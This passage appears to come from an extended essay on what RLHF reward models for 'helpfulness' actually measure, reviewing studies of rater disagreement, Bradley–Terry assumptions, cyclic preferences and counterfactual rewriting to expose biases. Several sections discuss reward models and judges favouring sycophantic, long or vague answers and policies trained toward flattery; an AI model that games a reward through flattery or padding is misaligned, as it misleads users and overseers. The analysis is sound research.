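In real images, traces of the source are often spread across many regions. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough for a network to identify the hospital system with at least 95% confidence. A chest drain can also lie over the collapsed lung it treats. Masking has the same limitation, as with the glaucoma networks that could use the size of the optic disc.

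Cooke and colleagues also cite the problem that some heat maps hardly change when researchers replace a network's learned parameters with random numbers. Such a map may mostly trace edges in the image. Heat maps can still suggest what to test. DeGrave and colleagues followed theirs up by moving the markers and shoulders in the images.

### Transferring a label that covers many things

Cooke and colleagues could ask for fluid around the lungs because radiologists broadly agree on what it looks like. For a vaguer target, researchers first have to decide which feature to change. That choice is harder when they edit chatbot answers to test a model of helpfulness.

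A model can pass all these tests even when its label doesn't correspond to a single attribute. The NIH collection lists 14 findings, including pneumonia, a hernia and an enlarged heart, and labels an X-ray with none of them "no finding". Suppose several hospitals adopt this list and call an X-ray with any of these findings "abnormal". A model could predict that label equally well at every hospital, and its score for an image could rise whenever someone edited in a listed finding and stay the same whenever someone swapped a marker.

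The model might be useful for deciding which X-rays a doctor should read first, but there is no single condition of "abnormality" for it to measure. A hernia and pneumonia have little in common except that both are on the NIH list. Fractures are not on that list, but they are on the one used for MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, so an X-ray that showed only a broken rib would be normal by one list and abnormal by the other. Testing the model at more hospitals that use the NIH list would not reveal that the meaning of "abnormal" depends on the list.

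## What a reward model for helpfulness is trained to predict

People who rate chatbot answers for helpfulness have no shared list of what to look for, unlike hospitals that use the same list of findings to agree on which X-rays to call abnormal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. They then train another model, the policy, to write responses that score highly. The policy is the chatbot that people use.

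### From the raters' instructions to the policy

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process and includes the raters' instructions. About 1,000 people in the United States rated pairs of responses, and the finished dataset covers 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Raters gave each response five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A response earned 4 for helpfulness if it was extremely helpful and matched "the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", and 0 if it was "not useful or helpful at all". These instructions largely define helpfulness by repeating the word. Raters also had to guess what the users needed, because they had not written the prompts.

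The reward model is itself a language model, with an extra layer that turns its internal activity at the end of a response into a number, or in this case five numbers. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the raters' scores. In one of their methods for training a policy, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely while penalising large departures from the original policy. The score was

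0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

These weights were chosen because they best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark for reward models. The policy maximises a weighted sum of predicted ratings, and the original ratings came from people who were guessing what someone else wanted.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of scores. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. The standard formula for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a reward r and sets

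P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that all raters judge responses on one shared scale. They can disagree, but only at random, and more often when two responses are close on that scale. The formula also implies that if 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% prefer A to C.

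Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that adding a different number for each prompt would not change how well the model fits either. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. The comparisons also don't show whether either response was good, since raters pick the better one even when both are useless. Scores from 0 to 4 avoid this problem if raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt.

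Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Users gain 1.2 points on average. If the 20% gained only 2 points, users would lose 0.4 points on average. In both cases, 80% of users would prefer the answer that leaves out the grants, so the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response is better on average.

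### How hidden differences turn into a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what they understand by "helpful". They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons affected by hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average win rate against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward.

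Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B's total is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first response | Fitted model's prediction |
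|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every pair wrong, but its predictions for each response add up to the right total (0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2 for A). The best fit always matches these totals when every pair is compared the same number of times, so the response with the most wins gets the highest reward.

The model therefore puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Its ranking (B, A, C) agrees with 66.7% of the judgements, while the best single ranking (A, B, C) agrees with 73.3%. Every rater in the example is consistent, but a developer who saw only the 66.7% might blame careless raters.

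B is a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of raters rank A last. But nobody decided to settle the disagreement this way. The result also depends on which other responses the team happened to collect, since without C the model would put A first. And the 60% who prefer A could put it first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's total to 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this.

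Real data don't match the theorem exactly. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so the Borda count for each prompt follows the majority. But a reward model also learns across prompts, so A, B and C could stand for three styles of answer that raters compare in many conversations. The model's scores could then reflect a similar compromise between groups of raters, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

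### Asking the same people again

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. None reached an AUC of 0.74 using the text alone. They suggest that each choice combines several unstated criteria and that raters are inconsistent, either of which could lower the AUC.

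Asking people to repeat their judgements can help separate the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same response 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than slightly better (58.6%), although with so few repeats that gap could be chance.

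Inconsistency in people's judgements limits how accurately any reward model can predict them. Suppose people have a settled preference in each pair and report it correctly with probability p each time. They then repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. In that case, a reward model that predicted every settled preference correctly would match only 80% of single judgements.

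A high repeat rate would not show that raters share a standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, like the people who gave "gavagai" a private meaning.

As with the photographs rated for "authenticity", comparing repeat ratings with agreement between people is more informative. If raters repeat 80% of their choices but agree with one another on only 60%, they differ in some lasting way, unless they remembered their first answers. Researchers need both figures for the same pairs, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters rarely judge the same response twice in the most widely used datasets.

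In the PRISM dataset, people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and some scored the same exchange more than once. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the rater had no real preference. In 14, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The other five cases looked like confusion or an unsettled opinion. These labels are interpretations, and because the researchers picked only inconsistent cases, the counts don't measure how common each kind is among all ratings.

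Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that rater inconsistency biases results in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the high ratings may cause the consistency.

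### Why raters disagree with each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for pairs on which raters chose different responses, leaving out those where everyone called it a tie or had only a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of a dataset called MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, including pairs that Wang and colleagues had discarded. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

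Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the responses without asking the raters. Two answers can differ in length without that difference causing the raters to disagree. The evidence would be stronger if they also counted these differences in pairs on which raters agreed.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) comes closer to the raters' reasoning by recording how they read the responses and the reasons they gave for their choices, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". Raters who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, which suggests that some disagreements are close calls. The link between raters' reasons and their agreement fell slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Noise and different criteria probably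 both contribute to disagreement, but these data don't show how much each does.

Dataset builders often remove disagreement before anyone can study it. Initial agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was 0.465, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues and the company that hired the raters clarified the instructions, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per response. It reached 0.791 after they dropped another tenth of the samples, whose ratings were too far apart. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also builds its labels from the three raters who agree most.

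Clearer instructions can give raters a shared standard, so part of this improvement is real. But keeping only the closest ratings raises agreement even without one. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. The final 0.791 is therefore weak evidence that helpfulness is a single quality.

Psychologists can check whether two groups understand a question differently by taking members who give similar answers overall and looking for questions that the groups answer differently. A researcher could do this with chatbot ratings, for instance by finding nurses and lawyers who score most answers alike and checking whether the nurses give higher scores to reassuring answers. If the nurses value reassurance more, a developer could train a separate reward model for them. If the lawyers instead thought the instructions told them to ignore tone, the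 developer should rewrite the instructions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend in such cases.

### Preferences that go round in circles

People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry rewards can't represent such a cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. It describes models that can represent cycles by giving each response several numbers and scoring the responses in pairs.

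A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

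*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if three or more raters' rankings are random in specified ways, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. One cycle among thousands of responses is enough to satisfy the theorem, so the result does not show that cycles are common.

Language models also produce cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes these cycles to several coherent rankings within one model, whereas earlier work assumed random errors around a single ranking.

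A cycle that keeps appearing with new raters is good evidence against a single shared scale, but the absence of cycles is much weaker evidence for one. In the 60/40 example, the raters had two different standards, yet no cycle appears because a majority prefers A to both other responses and everyone prefers B to C.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Instead of a single reward, a model can predict a range of scores for each response. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and

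P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x. A large s means that the text of the response is a poor guide to how people will judge it. The researchers summarise a dataset by r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. They attribute the rest to hidden context.

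They tested this on HH-RLHF, which has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness, and 0.53 when they mixed the two without labeling which was which. The lower r² showed that the method could detect a mixture they knew was there.

A second version, which divides the scores into categories, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The order is the same, but the values differ so much that 0.89 can't mean helpfulness is 89% a single attribute. The method also counts careless answers as hidden context, so a low r² is evidence of different criteria only if repeat ratings show that carelessness was rare.

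Ordinary reward models give little warning that people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2 scores. The gap between its scores for two responses averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Their own model, which predicts a distribution of scores, was better at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, with an AUC 0.16 higher than standard reward models. A chatbot could use such a warning to ask users what they want, but the warning wouldn't show why people disagree.

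### Whether narrower targets are distinct

If "helpful" covers several things, a team can ask raters about each separately. Wang and colleagues did this, but the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943. Agreement between raters was about 0.79 for both attributes. If we treat that as a correlation between two raters, the formula for alpha given earlier gives a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three raters. If the errors were independent, two sets of scores for the same attribute would then have a correlation of about 0.92. The observed correlation is slightly higher, perhaps because the same person gave both scores at the same time and let one overall impression influence both.

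These ratings therefore give no reason to treat helpfulness and correctness as separate. This is partly because the instructions allowed full marks for correctness only if a response did everything the prompt asked. The choice of responses matters too. In an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, the correlation was 0.85. To test whether the two scores can differ, a team could write accurate answers that are far too technical for the person asking and see whether raters lower only the helpfulness score.

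Other attributes are clearly different from helpfulness. Verbosity correlated only 0.06 with it, and complexity 0.18. Coherence correlated 0.50, but raters agreed much less about coherence, and most responses scored near the top of the scale.

Language models used as raters often confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.89 when language models judge HelpSteer2 responses for helpfulness, but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. So a target that sounds more specific than helpfulness can be harder to measure consistently.

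Helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to tell apart. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model only on harmlessness comparisons, it predicted 49.5% of raters' choices about helpfulness, no better than chance. A model trained on helpfulness predicted 72.6%. The helpfulness model also scored the unsafe response higher on 52.4% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 25.1% for a model trained on both. They reduced that last figure to 13.4% by training a model on both to predict a range of scores for each response and judging the response by the low end, so that it scored well only if it looked good by both standards.

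### Fifty-four reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the same two targets more closely. They took six small language models, trained each on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness comparisons, or both, and repeated every run three times, which made 54 reward models. They then measured how often each model gave the highest score to the better response. These are average accuracies on four tests of helpfulness:

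| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| MT-Bench (easy) | 79.2% | 36.3% | 72.0% |
| LLMBar (neighbouring instruction) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar (written by hand) | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

In these two LLMBar tests, the worse response looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that training on harmlessness makes a reward model more robust to such responses. But the same models did far worse than chance on AlpacaEval. The first two columns add up to between about 86% and 116%, so the harmlessness models may have tended to choose whichever response the helpfulness models rejected. A model that generally gave lower scores to answers that look forthcoming would do well on LLMBar even if its scores didn't depend on the instruction.

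Separating harmlessness from helpfulness gave the team a more specific label, but the models trained on it didn't measure harmlessness either. They had mostly learned to favour refusals. In one benchmark, they chose correctly in 98.7% of the cases where a chatbot should refuse, but in only 5.8% of those where it should answer.

Tanwar and Atanasova found that training on both targets loses much of what the specialised models can do. Of the items that at least one kind of specialised model got right, the mixed models also got right an average of 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This measure exaggerates the loss. If two specialised models always disagree, one of them is right on every item, and no single model could be expected to match both. The measured loss is then the mixed model's error rate. On the LLMBar test with neighbouring instructions, for example, the mixed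 models kept 24% of the correct answers, close to their overall accuracy of 21%.

Inside the models, nearly half of the neurons most active on helpfulness or harmlessness data were the same for both. Some of that overlap may come from neurons that are active on almost any text. In a stronger test, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the specialised models into the mixed ones. Activity from the helpfulness models and activity from the harmlessness models pushed the mixed models' scores in opposite directions. This supports the view that two different targets compete inside a single reward.

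### Looking for the parts inside a reward model

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing reward models contain information about six narrower targets: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each target, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity. The easy version of MRMBench, their benchmark, has two possible answers per target, such as "correct" and "incorrect".

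Language models that had never been trained as reward models did nearly as well. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 75.2%, and the four reward models of the same size averaged between 76.1% and 79.6%. The models probably contained most of the information before preference training.

The classifiers may have reached even these scores with little information about the targets. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as we would expect if their classifiers always gave the more common answer. One of the five, RM-Gemma-2B, has almost the same six scores as UltraRM-13B, a much larger model from another team, but in a different order. Perhaps both sets of classifiers gave the more common answer on every target, and someone put one row of the table in the wrong order. If so, always giving the more common answer gets 71.7% on helpfulness, and no reward model in the table does better, apart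 from UltraRM's misplaced figure. Reporting the score for this strategy on each target would settle the question, and training the classifiers on random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, would show how much they can learn by themselves.

A successful probe would not show that the reward depends on the information. A reward model could represent correctness accurately but hardly use it when scoring a response. The probes also can't show that helpfulness and correctness are distinct targets, because a classifier for each could succeed by using the same information.

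### Whether only the policy matters

A developer could reply that none of this matters as long as the policies are good. Like a student's total exam score, a reward could be useful even though it combines unrelated things. On every benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, at least one of their policies matched or beat Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained from the same base model with about 100 times as much data. Huo and colleagues report that reward models with higher MRMBench scores tend to produce better policies. Even Ghafouri and colleagues, who say that RLHF "has a foundation problem", concede that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent ratings would improve reward models.

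These are good reasons to keep using reward models, but someone still has to decide what makes a policy good. After one of Wang and colleagues' training methods, the policy's score on MT-Bench, their main test of helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. Whether the policy improved depends on how much truthfulness counts towards helpfulness, so the vagueness of "helpfulness" is a problem in evaluating the policy too. Another language model also assigned the MT-Bench scores. In the Pell Grant example, most users would be happy with a policy that keeps the grants from the students who need them.

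The reply also doesn't cover researchers who use a reward model to measure helpfulness. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to make benchmarks rank language models by helpfulness. They used reward model scores as the "ground truth" and gave more weight to the benchmark questions that best predicted those scores. For the largest language models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the reward model's ranking when the reward model was ArmoRM, but only 0.33 when it was a different one. Anyone using these rankings to decide which language model is more helpful needs to know which of the two reward models, if either, measures helpfulness.

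A reward model that works for one group of raters may also fail for another. In the study of people's own ChatGPT questions, existing reward models predicted only 58.8% of strong preferences on average, even though they had the same personal information that the chatbot had used. A model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%. Both kinds of model predict preferences, but calling them measures of helpfulness hides whose preferences they predict.

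The reply is strongest when developers can check a policy against something other than ratings, such as whether a user's program ran or whether a student later solved a similar problem alone. The reward is then only a training tool, so it matters little whether "helpfulness" refers to a single attribute. Without such a check, developers depend on the reward model to judge responses that no rater has seen. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring responses, so a reward model that matched the raters' choices by favouring long or flattering answers could reward length and flattery even where the raters would have objected.

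## Finding the shortcuts a reward model uses

A developer who suspects that a reward model favours long answers might first check whether its scores rise with length. They often do, but this doesn't show that the model rewards length itself, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer detailed and comprehensive answers, which take more words.

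Suppose one reward model gives a point for every relevant fact and another gives a point for every 50 words. If every answer in the test data has one relevant fact per 50 words, the two models give identical scores, and no analysis of those scores can tell them apart. That requires a new answer that breaks the pattern, such as an old answer with 100 words of padding added. The padding leaves the first model's score unchanged and raises the second's by 2.

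The old and new answers are a counterfactual pair, like an X-ray before and after someone swaps its marker. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward model counterfactually invariant to length if changing only the length would never change the score:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been at length z. They consider such pairs very hard to make, since it is difficult to halve an answer without losing anything but words. The definition also doesn't say which features ought to be irrelevant. A footnote in the paper explains that "true" causes are whatever the user believes them to be.

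How much a reward model could gain from using length as a shortcut depends on its training data. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that length was a stronger clue to the preferred response in a dataset built from Reddit upvotes than in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF. Even in the Reddit data, pairs of equally long responses contained other clues to which one was preferred.

### Rewriting an answer twice

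The obvious way to make pairs in bulk is to have a language model edit the answers, but the model may change more than it was asked to. In one example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), the researchers asked GPT-4o to make a typo-filled film review start with a consonant instead of a vowel and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would make it look as if starting with a vowel had lowered the reward by two points.

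Their solution is to rewrite the review again, so that it starts with a vowel once more, and to compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. For a response that originally has the feature,

effect = reward after removing the feature and restoring it − reward after only removing it.

If a response lacks the feature, the editor adds it and then removes it. The feature's effect is the reward after the first rewrite minus the reward after the second, averaged over many responses. Both rewards come from rewritten texts, so any change the editor makes to every text cancels out.

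Reber and colleagues tested the method where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In reviews that started with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. Comparing the original reviews, or comparing each original with a single rewrite, made starting with a vowel look increasingly harmful to the score, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. They then replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects whether a review is positive, which should ignore length. The double rewrite again showed almost no effect of length, however strongly length was correlated with being positive in the data.

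On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than comparing existing long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simpler comparison.

The proof that the method works assumes that the editor makes the same unintended changes whether it adds or removes the feature, and that these changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well. The assumption probably fails when the feature is length, because lengthening an answer tends to add facts and shortening it tends to drop them. If facts raise the reward, the method exaggerates the effect of length, which would strengthen the suggestion that length bias is overstated. But if lengthening also makes the writing clumsier, the method could understate the effect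 instead.

### Five features that models and people judge differently

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to compare models with people. It studied five features common in AI-written text: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

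They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used technical questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to increase the feature, and rewrote it again to reduce the feature.

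Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. The researchers compared these verdicts with the choices of four reward models, all trained on one collection of preferences called Skywork, and of three general language models acting as judges. They calculated two rates:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

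A reward model can have the same skew as the raters and still disagree with them. For example, both could prefer the flattering answer in half of the pairs but disagree about every pair. In the sycophancy results, the reward models' skew was close to people's, but their choices conflicted in 40.6% of pairs.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. They preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't actually favour jargon but objected to it less than people did. If a model and a group of people chose independently at those two rates, they would conflict in

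0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of pairs. The observed conflict over jargon was above 50%, so the reward models' choices there gave no indication of which answer people would prefer.

The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by a reward model. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model. People thus had a slight tendency to choose answers with less of a feature, while the model had a moderate tendency to choose answers with more.

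Structure was the exception, because the reward models' strong preference for it mostly matched what people wanted. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, and the two conflicted in only about 13% to 15% of pairs. The language-model judges had a different weakness, preferring the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Results from checking one kind of model therefore don't carry over to the other.

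The pairs don't always isolate one feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example for vagueness, the specific answer is in ordinary paragraphs and the vague one is a series of labelled points. Since the reward models strongly favoured structure, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be due to the list format.

### Where the preferences came from, and a partial repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. The researchers think the reward models turned such imbalances into exaggerated preferences. That is plausible for jargon, but the imbalance was larger for structure, where the models and people agreed most. Training one model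 on the original data and another on a balanced version would test the explanation more directly.

They then tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the models further on the results. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

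| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly different from zero. The new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, so they teach a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That works for jargon, which people in the study disliked, but there was little reason to expect it to help with structure, which they liked.

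### When the raters are the standard

Calling a conflict "miscalibration" assumes that the human majority was right, or at least that it had a settled view. The study's agreement figures make this doubtful for two of the features. They imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, and on 19 of the 85 sycophancy pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree about a quarter of the time, or on roughly 22 and 21 pairs. (Raters could also declare a tie, which makes the expected figures slightly lower.)

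People leaned towards shorter answers overall. But on any particular pair, another three raters might well have preferred the other answer, and no reward model could be expected to predict that. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or giving less weight to judgements from people who have no real preference. To apply this here, one could show every pair to a second group of three raters and count conflicts only where both majorities agree.

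Agreement was higher for jargon (29 unanimous verdicts out of 91), structure (40 of 95) and vagueness (56 of 98). However, three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was testing and could probably recognise the vague answers. The repair's largest improvement is therefore in agreement with the researchers.

A vaguer target, such as helpfulness, causes problems even before anyone judges the pairs. Reber and colleagues give two possible instructions for editing an answer's helpfulness. One asks the editor to make the answer more helpful, and the other adds that this means "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The second would usually make the answer longer. The wording of the instruction could then affect whether a reward model seems to respond to helpfulness or to length, and rewriting twice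 can't show which wording is right.

### Recognising who wrote the answer

The tests for sources also apply to text, where the source is often the language model that wrote a response. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video and choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in it. Seven language models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models.

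Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. It scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy, where guessing scores about 50. A much larger model that received the descriptions, video frames and sound scored 66.8. The larger model could have identified the writers without being given their names, since another classifier could tell from a description's wording which of the seven models had written it 99.5% of the time.

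The scanner in the hospital example doesn't cause pneumonia, but the model that writes a description does determine its accuracy. The seven models won between 32% and 79% of their comparisons, and some may have been better at describing emotions. Recognising which model wrote a description could therefore be a fair guide to its quality, but it doesn't replace checking the description against the video.

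A judge that received only the text scored 66.5, almost the same as the one that also received frames and sound from the video. This is the stronger evidence that the trained judges weren't checking the video.

Yang and colleagues also looked at the 552 pairs in which people preferred the description from the model that usually loses. The trained judges chose the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these pairs, which suggests that they relied on the writer's style. But only one person rated each pair, so some of the labels are probably mistakes, and a good judge would choose the usual winner in those pairs too.

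Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the data so that any two models win equally often against each other. The same precaution makes sense for reward models in general, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly favor text from the language model they were built on.

### Good reasoning or a finished solution

A reward can also mislead researchers when they use it to label data. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) wanted to find features inside a language model that mark good reasoning. They took attempts at problems from a public collection produced by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt had a reward between −1 and 3. After removing very short or incoherent attempts, they labelled 1,000 with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad.

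They then trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Heap and colleagues tested on random networks, on a language model's internal activity while it processed these attempts. They used a silhouette score to measure how well the features separated good attempts from bad ones. This score approaches 1 when examples lie close to their own class and far from the other. The score was 0.005 for all 16,384 features, but 0.79 after they selected the features that best separated the classes and mapped them into fewer dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that selecting features this way and then scoring them on the same examples guarantees some improvement.

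The good attempts were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. To find out what else differed, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in the attempts. It had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out attempts, without using the language model's internal activity. The phrases that most strongly predicted a good attempt included "boxed" and "final answer". A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good attempts and 69% of the bad ones, so the box alone gives an AUC of 0.65 by the earlier formula for two websites. Length, the box, and whether the attempt had closed its reasoning section together gave an AUC of 0.70.

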